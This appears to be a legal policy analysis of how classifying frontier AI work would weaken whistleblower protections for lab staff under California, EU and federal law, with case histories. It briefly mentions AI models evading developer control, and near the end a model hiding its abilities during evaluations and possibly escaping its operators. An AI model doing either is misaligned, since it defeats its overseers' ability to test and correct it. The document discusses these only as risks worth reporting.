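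Sibel Edmonds, a contract linguist at the FBI, lost a whistleblower case because of the state secrets privilege. The bureau ended her contract in 2002 after she reported security problems and suspected misconduct by a co-worker. She sued, the attorney general claimed the privilege, and a judge dismissed the case in 2004. In early 2005, the Justice Department's inspector general published an unclassified summary that largely supported her account and concluded that her allegations were at least a contributing factor in the decision to end her contract. The D.C. Circuit still upheld the dismissal of her suit, so she could not use the underlying evidence to win damages.

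In 2009 the Justice Department adopted a policy against using the state secrets privilege to hide lawbreaking or avoid embarrassment, but it gave plaintiffs no right to enforce the policy.

### Finding a lawyer who may hear the facts

An insider facing any of these measures needs a lawyer, but she cannot lawfully show classified evidence to one who lacks authorization. Such a lawyer can explain the law in general terms but cannot read the report the client wants to disclose. The government decides which lawyers to authorize, even when it is the opposing party.

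Mark Zaid, a Washington lawyer who represents intelligence and military employees, had held a security clearance for more than two decades. In 2019 he represented the whistleblower whose complaint about President Trump's dealings with Ukraine led to Trump's first impeachment. In March 2025 Trump signed a memorandum telling agencies to revoke the clearances of Zaid and 14 other people (Cappelletti, 2025, *Judge blocks Trump effort to strip security clearance from attorney*). Agencies then denied Zaid access even to a whistleblower complaint he had helped a client file, and he turned new clients away.

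On December 23, 2025, Judge Amir Ali of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia ordered the government to stop enforcing the memorandum against Zaid. He found that the only reason for the revocation was Zaid's work for whistleblowers and other clients opposed to the government. Ali held that *Egan* did not bar his suit, because Zaid was challenging the lack of an individual assessment, not the result of one. He concluded that Zaid would probably succeed on three claims, including that the government had interfered with his clients' right to choose their lawyer.

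The government appealed the order restoring Mark Zaid's security clearance. In its February brief, it argued that the Constitution gives decisions about access to secrets to the executive branch and that courts may not second-guess them, according to the Washington Examiner's *Judge overstepped by ordering Mark Zaid's security clearance restored* (2026). The D.C. Circuit heard the case in May 2026. Law & Crime's *A blank check for forbidden government retaliation* reported that Judge Neomi Rao asked what would happen if a president revoked the existing procedures and then made an individual decision himself. Zaid's lawyer replied that a court could still examine how the president had done it. In July, the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Zaid v. Executive Office of the President* listed the case as ongoing.

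Rao's question points to the limit of Zaid's victory. Ali's order lets agencies revoke the clearance again through their ordinary process for independent reasons, and the government raised that possibility in January, according to Law360's *Mark Zaid v. Executive Office of the President, et al*. Zaid won because agencies had skipped the individual process that the FBI went through in Lee's case, which Lee lost. If courts keep to that distinction, officials who want to punish a whistleblower or her lawyer have good reason to go through that process first.

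### Visas and unvested equity

Classification could end some researchers' careers at frontier labs even if they had disclosed nothing. Foreign nationals do not qualify for a clearance, so a lab whose main project became classified would have to move them to other work, obtain limited access for them or let them go. Retaliation law would not help, because the lab would not be punishing them for a report. Discrimination law would help little, because it lets employers require citizenship to comply with a law or government contract.

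Losing the job can also mean leaving the country. A worker on an H-1B visa, the usual one for skilled staff, generally has at most 60 days after her employment ends to find another sponsor, change her immigration status or depart. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, argue that this keeps visa holders silent and that the AI whistleblower bill pending in Congress does not address the problem. They propose that a worker who makes a credible showing of retaliation should receive work authorization and protection from removal for up to two years, renewable while her complaint is pending. That would help someone whose employer withdrew her visa petition after she reported a danger, but not someone who lost her job simply because her project became secret.

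Pay structures add pressure on citizens and foreigners alike. Gitau and colleagues cite self-reported median pay of about $557,000 a year for Anthropic engineers, 44 to 57 percent of it in equity. The equity vests in stages, and staff who leave normally lose the unvested part, so an engineer who resigns in protest can lose as much as one the company fires. By these figures, the $300,000 cap on damages in a clearance appeal is roughly one year's equity, and it is unclear how much of the remaining equity an agency would count as back pay. Courts have not settled how to value unvested shares in retaliation cases, so Gitau and colleagues want the AI bill to name equity explicitly.

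Vested equity can be at risk too. In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher leaving OpenAI, refused to sign an exit agreement that barred him from criticizing the company, even though he expected to lose shares worth most of his family's wealth. OpenAI dropped the threat to his equity after journalists reported it. An employee bound by Form 312 would find it much harder to get similar press coverage, because she could not show reporters the classified facts behind her dispute.

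## What protects AI company staff who report today, and what would classification remove?

California law forbids AI companies from punishing staff who report lawbreaking to the government. A second state law, in force since January 2026, protects some staff who report a catastrophic danger. European law goes further, and a bill in Congress would cover the whole United States. Each of these laws protects reports to particular recipients. Classification would leave the laws in place but make it a crime to give most of those recipients classified information, and anti-retaliation laws are no defense to that crime.

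### The OpenAI exit agreements

The campaign for AI whistleblower laws began with the exit agreements that Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign at OpenAI. *Protecting AI Whistleblowers* (Bullock and Arnold, 2025) notes that the terms would have barred even criticism based on public facts. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) puts the equity he risked at nearly $2 million.

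In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published a letter asking for a "right to warn". They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws did not help them because many of the risks they feared were not yet illegal. Luskin, in *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers*, describes a separate complaint to the Securities and Exchange Commission, in which whistleblowers said that OpenAI's agreements required staff to get approval before disclosing anything to federal officials and to give up any whistleblower award.

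No law required those agreements, so OpenAI could drop them once the press coverage became embarrassing. Only the government can lift a classification. Courts would also be less help. *How to design AI whistleblower legislation*, from the legal research institute LawAI, notes that judges sometimes refuse to enforce a private nondisclosure agreement against a genuine whistleblower, but the Supreme Court enforced Frank Snepp's secrecy agreement with the CIA.

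### California's general law

Most frontier labs have their headquarters in California, where section 1102.5 of the Labor Code protects employees in almost every industry. Justia's *CA Labor Code § 1102.5* (2024) allows an employee to report to a government or law enforcement agency, a person with authority over her, or a colleague with authority to investigate the problem. She needs only reasonable cause to believe that the information shows a violation of a law or regulation, and the violation need not be her employer's.

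An employer can face a civil fine of up to $10,000 for each act of retaliation, according to Shouse Law, and the employee can sue for her losses. California also presumes retaliation if an employer fires or disciplines someone within 90 days of a protected report, though the employer can rebut this.

Section 1102.5 has a large gap for AI work. LawAI gives the example of a safety tester who finds that a model can help someone make a biological weapon if they get around its safeguards, which takes little effort. If the company releases the model anyway and breaks no law, the section does not protect a tester who tells the government. It also lets employers act against staff who breach the confidentiality of trade secrets. The federal trade-secret immunity would not help the tester either, because it covers only reports of a suspected violation of law.

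Suppose instead an engineer learns that an agency is using her lab's model to spy unlawfully on Americans. If the facts are unclassified, section 1102.5 protects her when she tells her manager, the FBI or the state attorney general. If they are classified, her manager may have no clearance, and a state attorney general is not normally authorized to receive them. Section 1102.5 contains no exception for classified information, so on its face it would still protect her job. But a court would probably hold that federal secrecy law overrides it, and the lab could say it fired her for committing a federal crime.

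A cleared engineer who reports only to authorized recipients is in a better position. In *Zeinali v. Raytheon* (2011), an engineer brought a state discrimination claim against a defense contractor that had dismissed him after the government denied him a clearance. The Ninth Circuit held that it could not review the government's decision but could consider whether the company applied its clearance requirement to everyone. Zeinali lost because he lacked evidence that the company had applied it unevenly. An engineer could similarly argue that her lab used a clearance rule as a pretext for punishing a lawful report.

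Section 1102.5 also protects an employee who refuses to take part in unlawful activity. Classification would weaken this protection less than the others, because refusing to build an illegal surveillance tool reveals nothing. But the employee may still need classified evidence to prove in court that the work was illegal, and the government could then use the state-secrets privilege to end the case.

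Staff would lose all protection under section 1102.5 if the government took over their lab and made them federal employees. The Labor Code's definition of an employee, quoted in CSUDH's *Whistleblower Protection Act*, includes people who work for private companies and for state and local bodies, but it does not mention federal employees. A state also generally cannot regulate the federal government without Congress's consent.

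### SB 53 and lawful federal activity

The California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), usually called SB 53, was meant to extend protection to reports of dangers that break no law. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. It protects reports to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or another covered employee with authority to investigate.

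Few people qualify for protection, because a "covered employee" must be responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. The law would protect a safety tester but probably not an engineer who builds training software. An earlier draft, as described by LawAI, also covered contractors, subcontractors and unpaid advisers. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, blames late amendments for the narrower eligibility. The final text improved on the draft in some ways. It bans contracts that gag covered employees, while the draft mentioned only rules and policies, and it lowers the casualty threshold for a catastrophic risk from more than 100 to more than 50.

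A covered employee may report a specific and substantial danger to the public that results from a "catastrophic risk". The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the developer's activities could materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The model must also have played one of several listed parts in that incident:

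- giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carrying out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evading the control of its developer or user

SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk excludes risks from "lawful activity of the federal government". The exclusion appears in both the business code and the Labor Code chapter on whistleblowers, and it applies whether or not the activity is classified. If an agency lawfully puts a model in charge of weapons, a tester who thinks the model will kill civilians cannot report that risk under the catastrophic-risk provision.

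The exclusion does not apply to unlawful federal activity, and the tester would probably keep her protection if she made a reasonable mistake about legality. But she would have to judge whether the activity was lawful, and the government's legal justification may be secret. Many abuses would fall outside the definition anyway. An agency that used a model to spy on millions of people would violate their privacy without causing any of the listed harms.

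SB 53 also indirectly protects staff it does not cover. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it, so a company that ignores its own framework now breaks state law. Any California employee with reasonable cause to believe this has happened can report it under section 1102.5. The biological-weapons tester in LawAI's example would therefore be better protected now if the company's framework ruled out the release.

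Classified contracts would remove much of this protection. Where SB 53 "strictly conflicts" with a developer's contract with a federal agency, the contract prevails, as does any federal law that preempts the act. A contract that forbids staff to discuss a project with anyone outside a list of cleared people conflicts directly with a right to tell the state attorney general. The exception also covers unclassified contracts, so an agency could get the same result by putting a confidentiality clause in one.

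Classification would also interfere with the law's internal reporting channel. Large developers must let covered employees report anonymously, update them monthly on the investigation, and share the reports with officers and directors every quarter. The government may have excluded some of those directors from classified information. A lab could not pass a classified complaint to them without making an unauthorized disclosure of its own.

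### Europe's wider protection and its exclusions

The European Union's whistleblower directive, adopted in 2019, requires member states to protect anyone who reports a breach of certain EU laws that they learned about through work. It covers contractors, shareholders, trainees and former staff as well as employees. Since August 2, 2026, it has also applied to breaches of the EU's AI Act. The European AI Office, which enforces the Act's rules on general-purpose models, opened a channel for reports in November 2025.

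Unlike the California laws, the directive protects some public disclosures. A worker may go to the press if she has reported to the authorities and they have taken no appropriate action, normally within three months. She may go to the press first if she reasonably believes that the breach poses an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest. Besides protecting her job, the directive frees her from liability for breaking a confidentiality rule if she reasonably believed that the disclosure was necessary to reveal the breach.

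None of this applies to state secrets. The directive does not affect EU or national laws that protect classified information, and it leaves member states responsible for their own national security. Its relief from liability is expressly subject to both exclusions. The AI Act separately excludes systems used exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes, so their misuse is not a reportable breach of the Act. If a lab sells a model to both the public and an army, the Act still covers the model's civilian uses.

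The directive's protection also depends on where the employee works. An engineer in an American lab's Dublin office could rely on it through Irish law, but one in San Francisco who wrote to the AI Office would have no obvious way to enforce it against her employer in an American court.

### The AI Whistleblower Protection Act

The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (S. 1792), a U.S. Senate bill, would give staff nationwide a similar protection for reports to officials. Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, introduced it in May 2025 with five co-sponsors from both parties. *The Future of AI Regulation*, Smulison's article for the National Whistleblower Center, describes the bill and its House companion, H.R. 3460, as pending. Both will lapse when this Congress ends on January 3, 2027, unless it passes them first.

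S. 1792 would cover current and former employees and independent contractors. They could report a security lapse that might let someone steal state-of-the-art AI, or a failure to respond appropriately to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security. They could also report any violation of federal law during the development, deployment or use of AI, including an agency's illegal use of a lab's model, even if the lab itself had done nothing wrong.

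The bill would protect disclosures to a range of recipients, including regulators, law enforcement agencies, the attorney general, any member or committee of Congress, and people inside the company with power to act on the problem. Bullock and Arnold point out that it would not protect disclosures to the media or watchdog groups. They think this limit is sensible because a broader law might let disgruntled staff hand technical secrets to competitors.

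Under the bill, a worker who suffers retaliation would first complain to the Labor Department. If the department did not issue a final decision within 180 days, she could sue in federal court and ask for a jury. If she won, she would get her job back with the same seniority, twice her lost pay with interest, and compensation that includes legal fees. The bill allows up to six years to sue, but it borrows its complaint procedure from an aviation whistleblower law that gives workers only 90 days to file, so someone who waited longer might never reach court.

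S. 1792 protects only a "lawful act" of providing information, and it does not mention classified information. It names the members of Congress and agencies to whom a worker may report, but it does not authorize them to receive classified information. Suppose the engineer emails classified evidence of illegal surveillance to a senator's office. If the Espionage Act makes that email a crime, the email is not a lawful act and the bill does not protect her. The bill does forbid employers to make staff sign away their rights, which would defeat an agreement like OpenAI's, but the Espionage Act binds her whatever she has signed.

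The bill does not exclude classified work, so a cleared engineer who lawfully took her complaint to a cleared law enforcement official could claim its remedies, including a jury trial, which the clearance appeals process does not offer. Her case would still be difficult because the bill does not provide for Labor Department investigators to see classified evidence, and an order to give her job back would be of little use if the government had withdrawn her clearance. The bill's definition of an employer also does not mention the federal government, and courts usually require Congress to be explicit before they let anyone sue the government, so staff of a nationalized lab would probably have to rely on other laws.

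### The July 2026 amendments

In July 2026, Gitau and colleagues, writing for two nonprofits, the AI Whistleblower Initiative and the Center for AI Risk Management and Alignment, proposed amendments to S. 1792. The amendments would protect equity and visas and delete the words "failure to appropriately respond". Those words would make a whistleblower prove both that a danger existed and that the company handled it badly. The amendments would also cover outside evaluators, who often have no employment contract with the lab they test, and allow fines of up to 1 percent of a company's worldwide revenue for each violation.

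Sayidali and colleagues would also adopt California's 90-day presumption of retaliation. Proving an employer's motive is often the hardest part of a retaliation case. They cite a senior safety executive whom OpenAI dismissed in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. OpenAI said the dismissal was unrelated to her objections, and she denies the reason it gave.

The proposal on public disclosure resembles the European directive. It would protect workers who go public after official channels fail to act within a reasonable time, or who reasonably believe that those channels would be futile or that the danger is imminent and serious. But "disclosures involving classified information should not qualify" for this protection.

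The proposal does not name anyone else to whom a person with such information could report it. It also does not say what happens if a worker did not know that a fact was classified, or if officials classified it after she spoke. The word "involving" is broad enough that a lab could argue it covers a worker who publishes only unclassified facts about a partly secret project.

One of the other amendments might do more for people on classified projects. It would protect a worker who refuses an order she reasonably believes would require breaking federal law, and she could use that protection without disclosing anything. California employees already have much the same right, but a federal version would extend it to other states.

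### Government evaluators inside the labs

A new bill could make it easier for staff to reach federal officials. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline of the SAFE AI Act in November 2026, followed by a discussion draft. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the bill would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal or external use. Most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months.

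The bill's sponsors have not presented the evaluators as a channel for staff complaints. The Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) proposes safety frameworks, incident reporting and government oversight, but does not mention protection for staff who report. Staff could still benefit, because the evaluators would be federal officials. Section 1102.5 would protect an employee who told one about lawbreaking, and the trade-secret immunity would cover a confidential report of a suspected violation. Two rival bills, the MONITOR Act and the FRONTIER Act, rely instead on independent verification organizations. Private auditors are not government officials, so reports to them would not have the same protection.

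An evaluator could hear a classified complaint only with the right clearance and a need to know the facts. Someone assigned to test a commercial model would have no need to know about a secret military version of it. The evaluators would also work for the executive branch, which makes them a poor choice for an engineer whose complaint concerns an agency in that branch. Congress could solve the first problem by requiring each lab to have at least one evaluator cleared for all its government work. Solving the second would require a recipient outside the executive branch.

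### How each protection changes when the facts are classified

| Protection | What it offers for unclassified facts | If the same facts are classified |
|---|---|---|
| Labor Code 1102.5, reports | Protects California employees who report lawbreaking to managers or government agencies | Mostly lost; a report to a cleared recipient may keep its protection |
| Labor Code 1102.5, refusals | Protects employees who refuse to take part in unlawful activity | Survives, but the employee may be unable to prove her case |
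| SB 53, outside reports | Protects safety staff who report catastrophic risks to the state attorney general or a federal authority | Lost for the attorney general; lost for federal authorities too if a federal contract strictly conflicts |
| SB 53, internal channel | Lets safety staff at large developers report anonymously | Lost unless everyone who handles the report may see the information |
| EU whistleblower directive | Protects reports of AI Act breaches and some public disclosures | Lost where classified-information law forbids the disclosure |
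| Federal trade-secret immunity | Bars trade-secret charges and lawsuits over confidential reports to officials or lawyers | Survives, but gives no defense to secrecy charges |
| S. 1792 (pending bill) | Would protect reports to regulators, law enforcement, Congress and managers | Would protect only a report that secrecy law allows |
| July 2026 amendments (proposal) | Would protect public disclosure when official channels fail or danger is imminent | Would exclude public disclosures involving classified information |
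| SAFE AI Act evaluators (draft bill) | Would put federal officials inside labs, with no stated role in staff complaints | Could hear a complaint only if cleared for that project |

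## Which lawful channels stay open once the work is classified?

An insider can lawfully report classified wrongdoing to an inspector general, to certain officials of the agency that controls the secret and, if she follows a set procedure, to the congressional intelligence committees. Her protection against retaliation depends on who employs her. Two engineers who see the same abuse of a model may have different rights if one works on an Army contract and the other on an NSA contract.

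### Federal employees

The Whistleblower Protection Act of 1989 covers most federal employees, including the Commerce Department staff who test frontier models. An employee may report what she reasonably believes is lawbreaking, abuse of authority, or gross waste or mismanagement. She may also report a danger to the public's health or safety if it is both substantial and specific.

She is protected when she discloses information to the press, unless the information is classified or a law specifically prohibits the disclosure. In *Department of Homeland Security v. MacLean* (2015), the Supreme Court held that an agency's own regulation does not count as such a law. Robert MacLean, a federal air marshal, had told a reporter that the government planned to take marshals off some overnight flights. So if an agency labels an AI evaluation "sensitive" but doesn't classify it, a regulation alone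 cannot remove her protection, though a statute protecting companies' trade secrets might.

She can take classified information to an inspector general, to an official whom the agency head has designated, or to the Special Counsel, who runs a separate agency that investigates retaliation against federal staff. The Special Counsel must pass any foreign-intelligence secrets she reports to the president's national security adviser and the two congressional intelligence committees. The act also protects a classified report to Congress if the head of an agency outside the intelligence community classified the information and it reveals no intelligence sources or methods. A tester could therefore tell Congress about a finding that the Commerce Department had classified, but not one that the NSA had classified. The June 2026 order gives the NSA a leading role in classified testing, so this exception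 may help few AI evaluators.

### Contractors outside the intelligence agencies

Two similar laws cover people who work for government contractors and subcontractors. 10 U.S.C. 4701 applies to contracts with the Defense Department and NASA, and 41 U.S.C. 4712 to contracts with civilian agencies. An engineer can report gross mismanagement, waste, abuse of authority or lawbreaking connected with the contract, or a substantial and specific danger to the public. If her employer retaliates, she can complain to the agency's inspector general, who investigates. The agency head can order the company to reinstate her. If the agency refuses or takes more than 210 days, she can sue and ask for a jury.

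The two laws protect reports to members of Congress, inspectors general, law enforcement, contract officials, and company managers who investigate misconduct. But neither those laws nor the pending AI whistleblower bill gives an insider any right to disclose classified information to them.

Both laws also exclude the intelligence agencies. If a company works for one, its staff lose protection for any disclosure that relates to an intelligence agency's activities or that they discovered while working for one. The defense contractors' law therefore doesn't protect an engineer on an NSA project, even though the NSA is part of the Defense Department. An engineer on an Army project can also lose that law's protection if her company has an NSA contract and her report concerns the NSA.

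### Intelligence staff and contractors

50 U.S.C. 3234 protects intelligence employees and, since 2018, contractors' staff from retaliation for lawful disclosures to the director of national intelligence, inspectors general, supervisors, agency heads and the intelligence committees. The statute leaves enforcement to the president and does not provide for a lawsuit. Someone who suffers retaliation must first use her own agency's process. ODNI's *Making Lawful Disclosures* explains that she can then ask for an external review, much as she could if she had lost her clearance.

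That review is slow. At the end of March 2026, 28 requests for external review were under evaluation, according to the Office of the Inspector General of the Intelligence Community's *Semiannual Report* (2026). The office had closed three in the previous six months. It also completed six retaliation investigations, four of them with 2023 case numbers. It partly substantiated one and rejected the other five, including a contractor's claim that officials had cut off their computer access and recommended ending the contract. Some of these complaints were probably weak, but even a strong one can lead only to a recommendation. *Strengthening Protections for Intelligence Community Whistleblowers*, from the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight, calls legal protections without independent enforcement "toothless".

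| Insider | Main retaliation law | Who may receive a classified report | Who enforces the law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most federal employees | Whistleblower Protection Act | Inspectors general, the Special Counsel, designated officials; Congress in limited cases | The Special Counsel and the Merit Systems Protection Board, then an appeals court |
| Staff of defense and civilian contractors | 10 U.S.C. 4701 or 41 U.S.C. 4712 | Listed recipients who may lawfully have the information | The agency, then a jury |
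| Intelligence staff and contractors | 50 U.S.C. 3234 | Inspectors general, supervisors, agency heads; the intelligence committees through a set procedure | The agency, then a panel of inspectors general |
| Lab staff and evaluators with no government contract | No general federal law | Inspectors general | Nobody at federal level |

### An urgent-concern complaint, step by step

In 1998 the Justice Department told Congress that employees could not have a right to take secrets to lawmakers without their superiors' permission, because the Constitution gives the president control of national security information. Congress compromised in the Intelligence Community Whistleblower Protection Act of that year. An insider may reach the intelligence committees, but she must go through an inspector general first:

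1. She files a complaint with the inspector general of the intelligence community or of her own agency and says that she intends to report to Congress. If she does not intend to, the procedure does not apply. The inspectors general of the NSA and three other defense intelligence agencies act for the Defense Department's inspector general and must pass the complaint on within seven days, under the U.S. Code.
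2. The inspector general decides whether she is eligible and whether the matter is an "urgent concern". The term covers a serious or flagrant problem, abuse, violation of law or deficiency in an intelligence activity, as well as lying to Congress and retaliation. It excludes differences of opinion about public policy. If the matter is not an urgent concern, the process ends.
3. Within 14 days, the inspector general decides whether the complaint appears credible. If it does, it goes to the director of national intelligence or the agency head.
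4. That official has seven days to forward it to the intelligence committees, with any comments.
5. If the inspector general does not find the complaint credible, she may take it to the committees herself. She must first give notice and get the director's instructions, through the inspector general, on how to do so securely. The law sets no deadline for the instructions.

Courts cannot review the actions that the director or inspector general takes under this procedure. An insider whose complaint stalls could argue that doing nothing is not an action, but a judge could help her only if she won that argument.

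The inspector general's office received seven urgent-concern complaints between October 2025 and March 2026 and sent none to Congress. It decided that three were not urgent concerns. Of the other four, one was withdrawn, one remained open, and two came from ineligible complainants. One of the ineligible complainants alleged that a defense contractor had used Top Secret information to make reports that it sold to foreign militaries as open-source research. The complainant's employer did not count as part of the intelligence community, so the office referred the allegation to the Defense Department's inspector general and two law enforcement agencies. An engineer at a lab with only an Army contract could expect to be ruled ineligible for the same reason.

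### The Ukraine complaint of 2019

In August 2019 a CIA officer complained that President Trump had pressed Ukraine's president to investigate Joe Biden, his likely election opponent. Michael Atkinson, then the intelligence community's inspector general, found the complaint urgent and apparently credible and sent it to the acting director of national intelligence, Joseph Maguire. Maguire did not forward it to Congress within seven days. The Justice Department's *“Urgent Concern” Determination by the Inspector General of the Intelligence Community* (2019) concluded that he did not have to, because a president's telephone call with a foreign leader was not an intelligence activity under the director's authority.

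Atkinson told the House Intelligence Committee on September 9 that the complaint existed but did not describe its contents. The administration gave lawmakers the complaint on September 25, after press reports about it and a day after the House speaker announced an impeachment inquiry. Congress later gave inspectors general sole authority to decide what counts as an urgent concern, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Intelligence Community Whistleblower Provisions*. A director can no longer use a Justice Department opinion to overrule that decision.

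Trump fired Atkinson in April 2020. In April 2026 the director of national intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard, released documents about the case and sent the Justice Department a criminal referral. The referral sought investigations of both the complaint and Atkinson's handling of it, according to Cohen, Perez and Lyngaas in *DNI Tulsi Gabbard sends criminal referral over Trump’s 2019 impeachment*. In *DNI Tulsi Gabbard Exposes Conspiracy Used by Congress to Impeach President Trump* (2026), her office argues that the officer had no firsthand knowledge of the call, that Atkinson interviewed only four people and never asked for the call's transcript, and that the officer did not tell investigators about an earlier contact with Democratic committee staff.

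The first two criticisms are legally weak. The statute does not require firsthand knowledge, and a 14-day review only tests whether a complaint appears credible. The third is stronger, because the procedure has insiders go to the inspector general before the committees. If an insider first asks a committee aide for advice, officials can argue that she broke the rules.

Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, said the referral would discourage future whistleblowers and that this was probably its purpose. The laws against retaliation offer little protection because they forbid actions against a person's job or clearance, and they don't cover a request to prosecute someone who has already left the government.

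### The Gabbard complaint

Another complaint, which an intelligence employee completed in May 2025, took more than eight months to reach any member of Congress. It alleged that officials had restricted a highly classified intelligence report for political purposes and that an agency's lawyers, also for political reasons, had not reported a possible crime to the Justice Department. Bertrand (2026), in *Whistleblower complaint centers on sharing of classified intelligence*, describes the complaint as concerning Gabbard, who denied wrongdoing.

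According to a chronology by Whistleblower Aid (2026), a nonprofit law group representing the employee, acting inspector general Tamara Johnson told the employee on June 6, 2025, that the allegations would be an urgent concern if true but that she could not tell whether they were credible. The employee asked that day for instructions on contacting the committees. Three days later, after receiving new evidence, Johnson found the first allegation not credible, but nobody told the employee until the following February. Johnson's office asked for the instructions at least monthly and received none.

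Johnson's successor, Christopher Fox, blamed the delay on the complaint's complex classification, a government shutdown and the change of inspector general. He wrote that Gabbard told him in December that nobody had informed her of the request, according to the Washington Examiner's *Complaint against Gabbard alleges DNI withheld classified info for ‘political purposes’* (2026). She approved delivery on January 30, 2026, three days before The Wall Street Journal revealed the complaint's existence. Eight congressional leaders then read the complaint without taking notes and handed it back.

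That was less than the employee had asked for. The law lets a complainant contact the intelligence committees, which have many more members than the eight leaders. Gabbard's office argued that the delivery had met its duty to inform Congress and that the employee could tell the committees only that the complaint existed. In a February 24 letter (Sen. Mark Warner's office, 2026), Warner and Himes complained that the employee still had no instructions. They added that the copy shown to the leaders was heavily redacted and that officials had withheld the underlying intelligence report on grounds of executive privilege, a president's claim to keep certain communications confidential.

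The law lets an insider approach Congress even when the inspector general does not believe her, so that lawmakers can judge for themselves. Gabbard was both the subject of the complaint and the official who had to give the instructions. Her defenders have a reasonable point about the merits, since two inspectors general found that the main allegation did not appear credible, and Fox would not have called the matter urgent. Fox also wrote that the employee could not have known why officials limited the report's distribution, and that there are many legitimate reasons to do so.

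### Who in Congress may hear a secret

Members of Congress do not need security clearances, because their elected office gives them access. Their staff need both a clearance and a need-to-know. In practice, the executive branch and each chamber's rules limit what any member sees. Senators outside the Intelligence Committee may read the classified part of its annual bill under Senate rules, according to the committee's *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026). The House Intelligence Committee decides for itself whether other members may see its material.

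Even fewer members of Congress may be told about compartmented programs. The executive branch can limit notice of the most sensitive covert actions to the "Gang of Eight", the party leaders in both chambers and the heads of the intelligence committees, who also read the Gabbard complaint. The Defense Department reports on its special access programs to the armed services and appropriations committees, but the defense secretary can waive the normal report for a program and tell only the chair and senior minority member of each committee.

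If officials made a military AI project a waived program, the two intelligence committees might not know about it. An engineer covered by the intelligence whistleblower law would have a protected route to those committees but not to the ones that oversee the project. An engineer covered by the defense contractors' law could go to a committee that oversees the project, but only if its staff had access to the program.

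A lawmaker has more freedom to disclose classified information than the insider who supplied it. Senator Mike Gravel read the Pentagon Papers into a subcommittee's record in 1971, and in *Gravel v. United States* (1972) the Supreme Court held that the Constitution protected him and his aides from being questioned about the reading. That protection would not extend to an engineer who unlawfully gave a lawmaker classified material.

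The Senate committee's 2027 bill could help the committees learn more without relying on a whistleblower. It would require the director of national intelligence to report novel uses of AI to them before intelligence agencies deploy it, and it would require a review of AI in lethal targeting.

### How independent the recipients are

Under the U.S. Code's *Inspector General of the Intelligence Community*, the inspector general reports to the director of national intelligence, who can stop an investigation to protect vital national security interests. The director must then explain the decision to the intelligence committees within seven days. The statute also gives the inspector general access to records regardless of classification or compartment.

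In practice, Fox's office has no direct technical access to most records held by other agencies. It reported "substantive delays" in getting information and warned that it often has to request it from units close to, or even led by, the people under investigation. For an AI project, the office would need system logs and model evaluations, and the team under investigation might be the only one able to find them.

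There are also doubts about the inspector general's office itself. In May 2025 Gabbard placed an adviser there, Dennis Kirk, who continued to report to her. House Oversight Democrats (2025) asked the office for assurances that attacks on its independence had not compromised its work, while Gabbard's press secretary accused the office of political bias. Fox had been an aide in Gabbard's office before his confirmation, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Gabbard’s office denies wrongdoing amid scrutiny over whistleblower complaint* (2026). None of this proves that either inspector general decided wrongly, but it gives an engineer reason to hesitate before trusting the office.

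In January 2025 Trump removed about 17 inspectors general, including those at the Defense and Energy departments. The law required him to give Congress 30 days' notice and detailed reasons, and he gave neither. That September, Judge Ana Reyes of the federal district court in Washington found that he had broken the law. She declined to reinstate the eight who had sued, partly because he could give proper notice and remove them again.

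Trump also dismissed Special Counsel Hampton Dellinger in February 2025, although the statute allowed removal only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. A judge ordered him reinstated. In March the D.C. Circuit let the dismissal take effect during the government's appeal, and Dellinger dropped his case. The Merit Systems Protection Board lacked enough members to rule for several months that year. In December the D.C. Circuit held that the president could remove the board's members without cause.

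A president can replace the officials who hear complaints about his own programs, and courts have been slow to reinstate the people removed. This is true even if, as supporters of these removals argue, the president is responsible for the executive branch and must be able to choose who runs it.

### People and dangers that fall outside

An uncleared lab employee who learns of a classified abuse from a colleague is safer going to an inspector general than telling her manager. According to PolicyRisk's *Title 5, Government Organization and Employees*, the law treats an intelligence employee's disclosure of classified information to an inspector general as authorized even if she has no clearance, provided she follows security procedures. She should not put the details in an ordinary email. The employee in the Gabbard case first submitted a single page that left out compartmented information,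 and investigators then explained how to submit the rest.

It is less clear that this rule helps someone whose company does no intelligence work. The intelligence community's inspector general accepts complaints from anyone, and private citizens filed 101 of the 318 complaints in the six months to March 2026. But the law's confidentiality rule and its ban on reprisals apply to complaints from the intelligence community's workforce, so an engineer at a purely commercial lab might have her complaint heard and still lose her job.

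Outside evaluators have a similar problem. A nonprofit tester working under a government contract or grant has the same protections as contractors, subject to the intelligence exception. If only the lab hired her, she may have no federal protection, even if she finds the same flaw.

Insiders can use these channels to report some dangers even when no one has broken the law. The Whistleblower Protection Act and the contractor laws protect reports of a "substantial and specific danger", and an urgent concern can be a serious but legal problem in an intelligence activity. It is difficult for insiders to show that a risk from AI is specific enough. In a case about the chief of the U.S. Park Police, the Federal Circuit, which hears many whistleblower appeals, considered how likely, how soon and how serious the harm would be. A tester who reports that a model hides its abilities during evaluations,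 and might one day escape its operators' control, has a strong case only on how serious the harm would be.

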